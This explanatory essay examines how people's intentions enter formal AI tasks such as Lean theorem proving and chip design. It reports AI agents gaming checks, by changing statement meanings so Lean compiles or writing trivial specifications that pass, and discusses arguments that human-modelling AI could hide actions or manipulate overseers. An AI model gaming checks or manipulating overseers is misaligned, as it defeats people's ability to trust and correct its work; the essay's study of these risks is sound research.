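# Hidden human channels in nominally formal AI tasks

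## What a formal task is, and why some researchers want AI that does not model people

A formal task is one whose answers a program can accept or reject against a written specification. Proving a theorem is a formal task when the theorem is written in a language that a computer can check. Designing a digital circuit is a formal task when engineers have specified the circuit's exact output for every input. AI systems now do a good deal of this work. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and computers checked the proof.

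Some AI safety researchers are interested in formal tasks because an AI system confined to them might do valuable work while knowing very little about people. A system that gives advice or negotiates has to predict how people think and react, and the same knowledge would help it deceive them. By contrast, whether a theorem is true does not depend on how anyone feels about it. But people choose the theorem, read the result and decide what to do with it, so it is unclear how separate from people these tasks are.

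### Specification, output and checker

A formal task has three parts. The specification S is the formal text that defines what counts as a correct answer. The output y is what the AI system produces. The checker V is a program that computes V(S, y), which is 1 if y meets S and 0 if it does not.

A course that VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Vietnam, held in Hanoi includes a theorem small enough to show all three. Spread over three lines, it looks like this:

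```
theorem exists_sq_four :
    ∃ n : Nat, n ^ 2 = 4 :=
  ⟨2, rfl⟩
```

The top line only names the theorem. The middle line is S, the statement that there is a natural number n whose square is 4. The bottom line is y, a pair containing the number 2 and a proof that 2² = 4. The proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which works because the checker can compute 2² and find the same number on both sides of the equation. If an AI system offered 3 instead of 2, the checker would compute 3² as 9 and return 0.

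A circuit task might specify two inputs, A and B, each either 0 or 1, and require an output of 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Engineers call this function XOR. The specification is a table with four rows, and the checker compares the proposed circuit's output with each row.

| A | B | Required output | (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B) | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
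| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The longer circuit passes. The plain OR gate is right in three rows out of four, and V returns 0 for it all the same. *Circuit Transformer* (2024), a paper about a neural network that generates circuits, gives the general rule. For a function f with N inputs, a circuit g is valid only if it belongs to the set

C(f) = { g : g(x) = f(x) for every x in {0, 1}^N }.

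A circuit with N one-bit inputs has 2^N possible input combinations, and a mismatch on any one of them disqualifies the circuit. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 128 inputs and so about 3.4 × 10^38 combinations. That is far too many to test, so engineers instead use programs that prove that two descriptions of a circuit behave identically.

C(f) is an example of a set of accepted outputs, meaning all the outputs that the checker would pass for one specification. There is usually more than one. The circuit (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A) also computes XOR, with five gates instead of the four in the table's circuit. Even the toy theorem has several accepted proofs, since 1 + 1 would work as well as 2. The specification does not determine which accepted output the system returns.

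### Lean and Mathlib

The theorem above is written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and mathematicians then adopted it. A small piece of Lean's code, the kernel, checks each step of a proof against basic logical axioms. Lean's users share a library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Mathlib has more than two million lines and covers most undergraduate mathematics and a substantial part of what graduate students learn.

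The Riemann hypothesis fits the same scheme as the toy theorem, on a much larger scale. S is the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, added by a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025). The proof, y, is 17 million lines of Lean. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found it with the company's model, Claude, and released it on November 20, 2026. Several programs served as V. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. One of these checkers processed the entire proof in under 28 minutes, according to the log in *Verification files for the Lean proof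 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

Formal tasks are attractive mainly because nobody has to trust Claude, or follow its reasoning, to know that the theorem as stated is true.

### The case against human models

A human model is whatever in an AI system lets it predict what people believe, want, approve of or do. It can be a separate component, or it can be spread through the system's weights, as it is in a language model trained on human writing.

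*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the fullest case for doing without human models. Much safety research at the time took the opposite approach. Nobody knows how to write human values down as code, so researchers proposed that AI systems should learn them from what people say, choose and approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant object that such a system learns a proxy, because it sees what people approve of with limited time and information rather than what they would want on reflection. This makes audits less informative. If the system could predict what people would like, their approval of a plan after inspecting it is weaker evidence that the plan is good.

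Their second worry is manipulation. A system might look for security holes that its operators have overlooked, hide what it is doing, or persuade its operators to change their minds. A good model of human psychology helps with all of these, so these researchers regard modelling people as "very close to human manipulation in design space".

How much this proves depends on what "close" means. A program that forecasts tonight's electricity demand predicts the behaviour of millions of people but is not close to manipulating any of them. The claim is more plausible for a detailed, general model of how people reason and respond to what they are told. I think it is most convincing as a claim about inspection. An overseer with good enough tools might learn to distinguish a system that is modelling physics from one that is modelling people. It looks much harder to tell whether a system is predicting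 its overseer in order to help or to deceive, because the predictions are the same in both cases.

Ordinary programming mistakes are a further concern. If a bug reverses the sign of a system's objective, the system pursues the opposite of what its designers meant. A system meant to solve puzzles would then leave them unsolved, but one meant to satisfy human preferences would aim at what people least want. OpenAI's researchers met a small version of this later in 2019, while tuning the language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A bug flipped the sign of the reward while they slept, and by the end of training the model wrote fluent, sexually explicit text, which raters had been told to score lowest. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the very worst outcomes require information about people in this way. They add that a system that accurately encodes what people value gives other actors something to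 threaten.

Two of their points are more speculative. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer, a possibility the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". And because people pursue goals, a system built to predict them may be more likely to develop parts that pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds only a little risk.

Avoiding human models also has a safety drawback, because it means giving up some human supervision. People can supervise a system by judging its reasoning as well as its output, but those judgements carry a lot of information about the people who make them. Someone who trusts human oversight to catch bad reasoning will think losing this supervision outweighs the benefit, while someone who expects a capable system to fool its overseers may not. Kumar and Garrabrant do not present their arguments as decisive. They ask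 for more practical work on systems without human models, and they count systems with clear formal specifications among the existing approaches. Their example of a complex but "human-independent" task is theorem proving, although they doubt that such tasks are wholly free of information about people, or that solving them would be enough to make the future go well.

### STEM AI

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a training proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which show what a neural network computes internally, to make sure that the model is not reasoning about anything outside these problems. Such a model could be very good at science but far worse at deceiving people than one that models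 human behaviour in detail.

Hubinger does not claim that training on technical problems makes a model safe by itself. In the limit, the best problem solver would probably have goals that put it at odds with people, since resources and freedom from interference help with almost any problem. The safety has to come from inspecting the model, which might be easier if it does not model humans. But even a model that considers only what is in its sandbox could create another model that considers things outside the sandbox. Hubinger's two possible responses are to prevent the model from carrying out any internal optimisation of its own, or to make sure that any optimisation it does is short-sighted, with no regard for later consequences. It is unclear whether either would work.

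STEM AI could be enormously valuable for purely technical problems such as protein folding and nanotechnology. But it could not help align other AI systems, because that work requires thinking about people. It might even make matters worse by producing technology that speeds up AI development without making later systems safer.

Claude, the AI that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, is a general model that learned from a vast amount of human writing, not a STEM AI. Giving an AI a formal task does not guarantee that it has no model of people.

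### Where people come in

A formal task has a longer path than the formula V(S, y) suggests:

question → specification → output → check → reading → decision → consequence

This path has three human channels, which are points where a person's choice or judgement affects the task, or where the output affects a person.

People write the specification S. The checker can compare y only with S, not with what those people intended. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who believe they have proved something, warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it after the Riemann hypothesis. If the theorem is not already stated in Mathlib, a Lean expert has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. In chip design, engineers decide which properties to require of the circuit and which to leave unspecified.

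People read the output of formal tasks. Nobody will read all 17 million lines of the Lean proof, but mathematicians will have to study parts of it to explain its new ideas, which the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to. What they find may change what they believe and what they work on next. Studying an unfamiliar circuit may affect an engineer in the same way.

People decide whether to use the output, as when a company chooses whether to manufacture the chip or mathematicians choose whether to build on the theorem. A 1 from the checker shows that the output meets the specification, but not whether anyone should act on it.

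People also wrote the checker and chose its axioms. But they did so before the task began, and every task uses the same checker, so it makes sense to treat it as background.

### Four meanings of dependence

Two AI systems could submit the same proof of a theorem, even though one was trained only on mathematics and the other was trained on most of the internet and partly on users' ratings. V returns 1 for both, but most people worried about manipulation would feel differently about the two systems. Saying that formal work "depends on modelling people" can mean at least four things, and a single task can depend on it in some of these senses but not others.

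1. **Does the task need a human model?** This is about the problem itself: whether a system with no information about people could find an accepted output, and at what extra cost.
2. **Does the system acquire one?** A system may learn about people from its training data, or from the tasks it receives, even if it could do the work without that knowledge.
3. **Is the system rewarded for affecting people?** This turns on whether there is a feedback path, a route by which people's reactions to outputs change the system's reward, its training or its selection over rival systems. A system can know a great deal about people and gain nothing by influencing them.
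4. **Must designers, readers or institutions model people in its place?** Someone has to work out what people want before a specification is worth meeting, and someone has to foresee how they will use the result. If the AI system does neither, the work falls to the people and organisations around it.

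## How human intentions become formal statements in mathematics

Mathematicians usually pose problems in ordinary language, so someone has to rewrite a problem as a formal statement before a checker can use it. Human intentions enter a proof task at this step. A misformalisation is a formal statement that does not mean what its author intended. An AI system can prove a misformalised statement and still leave the original question unanswered.

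Misformalisations are common, even in statements that experts wrote by hand and checked. Repairing them sometimes requires working out what another mathematician meant, which takes a model of humans. The AI system searching for the proof does not necessarily need that model, because a person or another system can write the statement.

### From a sentence to a Lean statement

The extreme value theorem, a standard result in a first analysis course, says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. Without its proof, a Lean version looks like this:

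```
theorem extreme_value {K : Set ℝ} {f : ℝ → ℝ}
    (compact : IsCompact K) (nonempty : K.Nonempty)
    (continuous : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The curly brackets introduce K, a set of real numbers, and f, a function from real numbers to real numbers. The round brackets hold the hypotheses that K is compact, K has at least one point, and f is continuous on K. The last line is the conclusion that some point x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.

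Whoever writes this has to pick a formal definition for each term. Here the choice is easy, because Mathlib already has standard definitions of compactness and continuity. It can be harder in research mathematics. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, describe formalising the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal. They found that authors sometimes rely on unstated conventions that specialists know. For example, a "solution" of a differential equation can mean a function that satisfies the equation in the ordinary sense or in one of several weaker senses.

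A library definition can also mean something different from what its name suggests. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about a large collection of Lean problem statements, gives an example from group theory. The problem is whether a group can be divided into non-overlapping pieces of different sizes. The first Lean version used Mathlib's `Partition`, which for subgroups requires only that the pieces generate the whole group, and they can do that without covering every element.

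Conventions also cause trouble, because Lean assigns a value even to expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. In Mathlib, 2/0 is 0, and for natural numbers 2 − 3 is also 0. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, found a textbook statement that is true on paper but false under Mathlib's conventions. The statement is that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook assumes, without saying so, that the matrices are invertible, and the one-line proof multiplies any matrix in the set by its inverse to get the identity. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions without containing the identity.

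Formal statements can also go wrong on edge cases. A polynomial in Lean has a coefficient for every power of the variable, with zeros above its degree. Zero is even, so no polynomial satisfies a formal definition of "all coefficients are odd" that ranges over every power. The Formal Conjectures collection contained this mistake until its contributors limited the definition to powers up to the degree.

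The last step is review. In Formal Conjectures, people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics read each contribution. Contributors also prove small test theorems about new definitions to check that they behave as expected, and AI provers regularly try to prove or disprove the statements. A quick proof of a supposedly hard problem suggests that the formal statement may be wrong. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes one such prover, which found several misformalisations in the literature while solving open problems.

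### Why the checker cannot detect the intended meaning

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) compares the extreme value theorem with two versions that look almost the same. All three are valid Lean.

| Version | Requires K to be nonempty | Conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Yes | ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x) | True, and the intended theorem |
| Missing hypothesis | No | ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x) | False when K is empty |
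| Swapped quantifiers | Yes | ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x) | True for a trivial reason |

The theorem is false without the nonempty condition. The empty set is compact and every function on it is continuous, so the other hypotheses hold, but the conclusion requires a point in a set that has none. Most textbooks do not mention this case because readers would not think of it.

Swapping the quantifiers is worse, because the resulting statement is true. The faithful version requires a single x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. The swapped version lets x depend on y, so choosing x = y always works, since f(y) ≤ f(y). This proof uses neither compactness nor continuity. For example, the function f(t) = t on the points strictly between 0 and 1 has no maximum, because there is always a larger point, yet it still satisfies the swapped version.

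A checker returns 1 for the faithful version with a correct proof, and also for the swapped version with the one-line proof. Both results are correct, because the English sentence is not one of the checker's inputs. Someone might write the swapped version on purpose, as an exercise in handling quantifiers, and then it would be the right statement. The checker would receive the same text from that person as from someone who wrote it by mistake, so no improvement to the checker could distinguish the two cases.

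The missing hypothesis is easier to notice, because an AI prover will fail to prove the statement and may find the empty set as a counterexample. But until somebody finds a counterexample or a proof, the failure could mean either that the statement is false or that it is very difficult to prove.

To measure faithfulness, Mohammad and Sheikh had to bring people into the definition. They imagine drawing a formal statement I at random from those that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing the sentence. A candidate F is then faithful, up to a small error ε, if

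Pr[ F ↔ I is provable ] ≥ 1 − ε.

This definition is flawed because two theorems can be logically equivalent and still mean quite different things. Any two provable statements are equivalent, since anything that implies one also implies the other. The swapped version and the real theorem are both provable, so the definition, taken literally, counts the swapped version as faithful.

In practice, their method uses a weaker notion of "provable". It generates test statements from the English sentence and gives a program up to 30 seconds to determine which of them follow from the candidate. On statements with deliberately inserted errors, it caught 89.6% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 3% of the good ones. Flagging statements that the program could not prove caught only 41.2%, and flagging those that did not compile caught 11.4%. Zhang and colleagues' own equivalence test deals with the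 flaw more directly by requiring each proof to use the other statement.

### How often formal statements go wrong

The best evidence on careful human work comes from the *Annals of Mathematics* project. Browning and colleagues read 207 papers, chose 50 whose statements Mathlib could already mostly express, and spent ten months writing the formal versions by hand. Mathematicians with Lean experience then reviewed every statement in depth, looking for missing hypotheses and wrong edge cases. The team asked AI models to look for further errors only after this review.

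The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalisations (22%). For 7 other papers, they found that the published theorem lacked an assumption and was false as written. The remaining 32 had no significant problems. Since the team chose mostly the easier statements and reviewed each one in depth before the AI audit, an ordinary project would probably have a higher error rate.

Most of the published slips were trivial. One theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ. When ℓ = 1 the logarithm is 0, so the theorem would require a positive number to be at most 0. The authors clearly meant ℓ to be at least 2. Another theorem is false for polynomials of degree 2, so the degree must be at least 3. The team's rule was to correct such statements to match the author's presumed intent, and to ask the author when the intent was unclear. Twelve authors answered questions.

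The Formal Conjectures collection is much larger, and many of its statements are open problems. Browning and colleagues report that by 2 October 2026 it held 3,604 formalised statements, and that contributors had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations. The number of fixes does not give an error rate, since one statement can need several and some errors are still undiscovered. An audit of 100 statements in *Formal Conjectures* gives a closer estimate, having found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven of these had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. The weak ones are the most misleading, since a prover can get credit without proving the intended result.

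The same paper sorts 291 corrected misformalisations by cause. In 252 of them (87%), the informal text was accurate and explicit, but the person or program writing the Lean mistranslated it. Another 23 came from conventions that the text left unstated, and 16 from errors in the text itself. Most of these misformalisations were therefore failures to express a clear intention in Lean. The minority that involved guessing at an unclear intention can be the hardest to settle.

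In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) wrote programs to check five benchmarks used to score AI provers. The programs search for counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and risky expressions, such as a division where nothing rules out a zero denominator. Run on 13 versions of the benchmarks, containing 10,318 problems with many near-duplicates, they produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 were errors that a computer could certify. Half of those errors came from a single benchmark, whose files contained axioms that a prover could cite instead of proving anything. The other findings are only warnings, because a zero denominator, for example, may be harmless or intended.

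Contradictory hypotheses are especially risky because any conclusion follows from them, so a prover can succeed without doing the intended mathematics. One problem in the CombiBench benchmark concerned the smallest period of a repeating sequence. The formal version required that no number smaller than N be a period, but 0 is smaller than N and automatically counted as a period, so the hypotheses could never all hold.

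These defects distort scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 problems with certified errors, and neither solved any. After they corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. On another benchmark, provers scored lower on a repaired version because some of the original statements had been easier than the problems they formalized.

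### AI translation into Lean

AI systems now write many formal statements, including most recent submissions to Formal Conjectures. *M2F* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) describes an AI system that converted 479 pages of textbooks and research writing into 153,853 lines of Lean in about three weeks. The system keeps an edit only if it reduces the number of Lean errors or missing proofs, and neither condition tests whether the Lean preserves the meaning of the original text. But the system records which passage each Lean statement came from, so that someone can compare them later.

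Zhang and colleagues tested how faithfully an AI translates mathematical statements into Lean when it works to make the translations compile. They took 227 statements from four university textbooks and counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10. An AI agent itself built on GPT-5.2 produced Lean that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% were translated faithfully by this measure. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but were not counted as faithful, and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

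Much of this gap came from letting the agent see Lean's error messages. On average across combinations of tools, the messages raised the share of translations that compiled by 49.3 percentage points, but the share that passed as faithful by only 27.2. An agent can remove an error by changing what the statement means, and Lean does not detect the change. In one case, the agent had to express a condition about loops in a space. Its version compiled but never used the loop that the condition was about, so the condition always held.

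Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each wrote valid Lean for about 95% of the statements without any tools, and GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83.3% for each. It rejected 54 translations in total, but two AI models reviewed these and classified only four as translation errors. In most of the other cases, the judge had misread an unusual but correct translation, or the textbook statement was defective. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so the true error rate is unknown. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. Even so, for university-level statements the judge is now a larger source of apparent error than the translator.

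Large research projects are harder to review, because the meaning of a theorem can depend on definitions spread over many files. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects 197 examples from 18 such projects. Each example pairs an informal claim with its Lean version and the project definitions that version uses. The Lean version matches the claim in 87 examples and does not match it in 110. The researchers searched project histories for likely mistakes, so these figures are not an error rate.

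One example is a claim about a sequence of random steps. It assumes that each step averages zero given everything known beforehand, and that the step's value becomes known one moment later. In the Lean version, an index was off by one, so each step's value was known beforehand. A known value that averages zero must be zero, so the theorem applied only to sequences in which every step was zero. A reader could not see this from the theorem's wording and had to check the definition of "known".

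The best of six models, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of the examples correctly. When prompted for a more structured analysis, it caught 93% of the mismatches but raised more false alarms. Another AI model supplied most of the reference answers, and a person decided only the uncertain cases, so the scores partly measure agreement between AI systems.

Human reviewers also disagree about whether a translation is faithful. When three people reviewed the same translations for Zhang and colleagues, pairs of them agreed in between 76% and 91% of cases. One disagreement was over a theorem about a map between two groups. In the textbook, the theorem was that the map is injective and preserves the group operation. The Lean version included only injectivity, because the map's type already guaranteed that it preserves the operation. Two reviewers counted this property as missing and one did not. They understood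 the mathematics equally well but disagreed about what a faithful translation has to make explicit.

### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which fellow mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Problem 124 concerns which whole numbers are sums of distinct powers of given integers. At the end of November 2025, news spread that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, had proved it in Lean on its own.

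In a discussion among Lean users, preserved in Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who later led the *Annals* project, wrote that before anyone got excited, somebody who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the formal statement was correct. Bloom replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the problem it solved, but that he had asked two versions. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which appeared in two little-known problem collections in 1997, rather than the harder one from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three co-authors. Bloom thought the easier version was about as difficult as a mathematics competition problem.

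In remarks that appear in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, the mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis from the problem. Without it, the problem follows from Brown's criterion, a known test for whether the terms of a sequence can add up to every whole number. Nobody had noticed until Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, ran the company's AI, Aristotle, on the problem.

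Erdős died in 1996, so nobody can ask him whether he meant to pose the easier question. Bloom suggested that he might have been thinking of the hard version and miswritten it, but called this pure speculation. There is some evidence against it, because the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which suggests that Erdős and his co-authors may have overlooked it.

Erdős's own text in the 1997 collections omitted the hypothesis that makes the problem harder, so even a perfect translation would have produced the easy version. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they call the case a misformalisation that went unnoticed until the AI, Aristotle, found a trivial proof. The Lean statement did at first include an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof did not use it, so the proof solves Erdős's problem if he meant what he wrote in 1997.

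Aristotle could find the proof without considering what Erdős was thinking, but the people who assessed its importance had to work out which question he had meant to ask.

### Who needs a model of the author

Choosing between possible formal statements of an unclear text requires some model of its author. One *Annals* paper defined a constant as the "least real number" with a certain property, but no least number existed. Browning and colleagues changed "least" to "greatest" after finding the definition with "greatest" in another paper by the same author. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom did similar work on the Erdős problems, figuring out the most sensible version of each one that Erdős had stated ambiguously.

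A reader can often spot a possible error in a formal statement while knowing little about what its author intended. Mathematicians generally intend their theorems to be true and their open problems to be difficult, so a reader can suspect an error when a theorem fails for the empty set or a famous problem has a two-line solution. These signs don't prove there is an error, since Erdős problem 124 had a short solution and may still have been what its author meant.

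The AI prover doesn't need to model anyone if a person or a separate AI translator interprets the text and gives it the finished formal statement. A prover that interprets the text itself needs at least some of the knowledge a translator would need. Today's general-purpose models can both translate and prove, so the two tasks are separate only if developers choose to separate them.

Once people have settled how to state a problem formally, translators no longer have to guess what it means, and every later prover can use the same statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis against a formal statement already in Mathlib, so nobody had to reconstruct what Bernhard Riemann had meant in 1859. *Formal Conjectures* reports two more cases from 2026: a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture about polynomials, and a solution to a long-standing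 problem about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere. In both cases, researchers produced formal proofs against statements that were already in the collection.

In a reply to Kumar and Garrabrant, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a broader objection to doing without human models. Getting the behaviour people want means selecting it from all the ways an AI system could behave. Each bit of information halves the number of candidates, so 20 bits can select one behaviour from about a million. A general preference for plans with little impact on the world supplies only a few bits. Shah argued that the most useful systems will be those that obtain the most bits about what people want and interpret them correctly. But a system with a good idea of what people want already understands people well, even if no separate part of it is a human model. He argued that avoiding human models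 would therefore greatly reduce performance. Shah thought tools with formal specifications might be an exception, but expected a limit to their usefulness.

The argument is right that the information has to come from somewhere. Choosing the faithful extreme value theorem over the two faulty versions takes about 1.6 bits, which the checker cannot supply. But a mathematician who writes the correct statement has already turned an intention into a precise condition. The prover can use all of that information without knowing why anyone wanted it, or even that anyone did. Shah's conclusion therefore applies to a prover only when the statement leaves something for it to interpret.

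The work then falls on whoever writes the statements. Browning and colleagues needed ten months for 50 theorems, and judged that 30 of the 207 papers they read rely on definitions that would take a major research project to formalise. AI translators can do much of this work faster, but they need to interpret what mathematicians mean, which brings a model of humans back into the process, one step before the prover.

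## How human priorities enter chip design

A chip has to be fast, small, cheap and energy-efficient, and improving one of these often makes another worse. Engineers therefore have to decide how much each one matters, as well as what the circuit should compute. They write some of these decisions into the specification as numbers, such as a minimum clock speed, but leave others out. An AI system can then design a chip that meets the whole specification but that its users would not want.

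### From written requirements to a layout

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AI agent that designed a simple processor from 219 words of requirements. The processor had to run RISC-V, an open standard set of instructions, and average at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. The agent also had to aim for a clock speed of 1.6 GHz and the highest possible score on CoreMark, a standard speed test.

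The agent first wrote a circuit description, code that specifies what the circuit does in each clock cycle. It then ran test programs on a simulation of the circuit and on Spike, a program that imitates a RISC-V processor, and compared the results. In one test, the third value the circuit stored was wrong. The agent traced the error to an instruction that the processor should have skipped after a jump. Once the circuit matched Spike, the agent used design software to turn the description into a layout, the file a manufacturer uses to make a chip. The whole process took 12 hours.

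People make choices at every step of this process, including the steps that software carries out.

| Step | What it produces | What a program checks | What people choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A list of functions and targets | Nothing yet | What the chip is for, and its speed, size and power |
| Circuit description | Code for each clock cycle | Whether the circuit matches a reference and has the stated properties | The reference, the tests and the properties |
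| Synthesis | A list of logic gates and connections | Whether the gates compute the same function as the code | The available gates and the target clock speed |
| Placement | A position for each component | Whether components fit without overlapping | The chip's area, and how to trade one measure against another |
| Routing | The paths of the metal wires | Whether wires are far enough apart and signals arrive on time | The manufacturing process and the acceptable margins |
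| Manufacture | Physical chips | Whether each chip responds correctly to test signals | Whether to pay for production, and which chips to sell |

The finished processor ran at 1.48 GHz. Krishna and colleagues had worded the 1.6 GHz target as an aim, so they could decide whether this was good enough. The limit on cycles per instruction was strict, and without it the agent sometimes designed a significantly slower processor. The comparison with Spike could not detect this, because a slow processor can compute the same results as a fast one.

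Mistakes in a commercial design are expensive. Krishna and colleagues put the cost of a leading-edge chip at well over $400 million, and a single attempt at manufacturing can cost tens of millions. Checking the design often takes more than half the budget.

### Properties that hold for the wrong reason

Because engineers cannot test every situation, they also use model checkers, programs that prove that a property holds in everything a circuit could ever do. A typical property of a circuit that shares one memory between several processors is that every request is eventually granted:

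always (request → eventually grant)

The arrow means "if … then", and an if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false. Suppose an engineer accidentally connects the request signal to a constant 0. No request can occur, so the property holds even if the circuit could not grant anything. Engineers call this a vacuous pass. The same thing happens if the request signal is connected correctly but the engineer's assumptions about the circuit's surroundings rule out requests.

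*LASA* (2025), a paper about using language models to write security properties for chips, gives the general definition. A circuit satisfies a property vacuously if the property holds and some part of the property makes no difference to whether it holds. Here that part is "grant", and the property would still pass if "grant" were replaced with "the circuit shuts down".

Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM, who gave the first formal treatment of the problem in 1997, reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs of formal verification. This figure summarized their experience with early drafts rather than a controlled count. Commercial model checkers now check for vacuity as a standard step, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026). In a different field, *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) found a much lower rate, with 2 vacuous properties out of 207 in small programs for industrial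 controllers. One of the two concerned a pump that the program never turned on.

A vacuous property resembles a theorem with contradictory hypotheses, but it is not always a mistake. The engineer may have disabled requests on purpose in this version of the chip. A program can report that no request ever occurs, but someone who knows what the circuit is for has to decide whether that is a problem.

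AI systems that write their own properties or tests have an extra incentive to produce trivial ones. *SpecRL* (2026), a paper on training AI to write software specifications, explains that a trivial specification that passes can earn more reward than a meaningful one that fails, so its training method gives trivial specifications no reward. *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (2026) found that AI-written tests frequently failed to check the intended security property. Some of the model's repairs also removed a vulnerability by changing what the circuit was supposed to do.

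Tests can be too strict as well. A common method compares a circuit with a reference in every clock cycle. *BEHAVE* (2026) shows that this method rejects a correct circuit that takes a different number of cycles, even when the task allows the difference and the circuit is smaller.

### How one weight changes the winner

Many chip design tasks have no single right answer, so engineers score the candidates. In placement, the largest components are blocks called macros, such as memories, and their positions affect almost everything that follows. AlphaChip, a system from Google, learns to place them one at a time by trial and error. Measuring the true quality of a layout takes design software several hours, according to *On Joint Learning for Solving Placement and Routing in Chip Design* (2021), which is too slow for a system that learns from thousands of attempts. AlphaChip therefore minimises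 a cost that a computer can calculate quickly:

cost = wirelength + a × density + b × congestion

Wirelength estimates how much wire the layout needs. Density measures how tightly components are packed, and congestion measures how much wiring has to share the same space. People set the weights a and b, which determine how much density and congestion count relative to wirelength. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the first paper on the system, used a congestion weight of 0.01 and set a hard limit of 0.6 on density instead of including it in the cost function.

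The measures conflict. *MaskPlace* (2022), a paper on another placement system, reports that forcing congestion down on a test design made the wires longer.

Two real layouts show how much a weight can matter. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compares AlphaChip with simulated annealing, an older method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. These figures are for a design with 324 macros. The congestion and density weights are both 0.5, except in the last column, where the density weight is 0.1.

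| Layout | Wirelength | Density | Congestion | Cost, density weight 0.5 | Cost, density weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | 0.069 | 0.960 | 0.788 | **0.943** | 0.559 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.068 | 1.020 | 0.756 | 0.956 | **0.548** |

AlphaChip's layout wins in the first case and loses in the second, although neither layout has changed. Its cost minus the annealing layout's cost is 0.017 − 0.060a, so AlphaChip wins only when a is above about 0.28. If one layout were better on all three measures, it would win with any positive weights.

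The example compares two fixed layouts. Both methods minimised the cost with weights of 0.5 and would probably have produced different layouts if the density weight had been 0.1 from the start.

A cost function only ranks layouts, but setting a maximum cost turns placement into a formal task. With a density weight of 0.5 and a maximum cost of 0.95, a checker would accept AlphaChip's layout and reject the other one.

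### The dispute over AlphaChip

In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Google's researchers reported that their system, AlphaChip, took under six hours to produce chip layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Cheng and colleagues tested it in 2023 and disagreed. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean defended AlphaChip in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), arguing that the test was unfair. They said it had skipped pre-training, in which the system practises on other chips, and had used far less computing power, stopped training too early and relied on older manufacturing processes.

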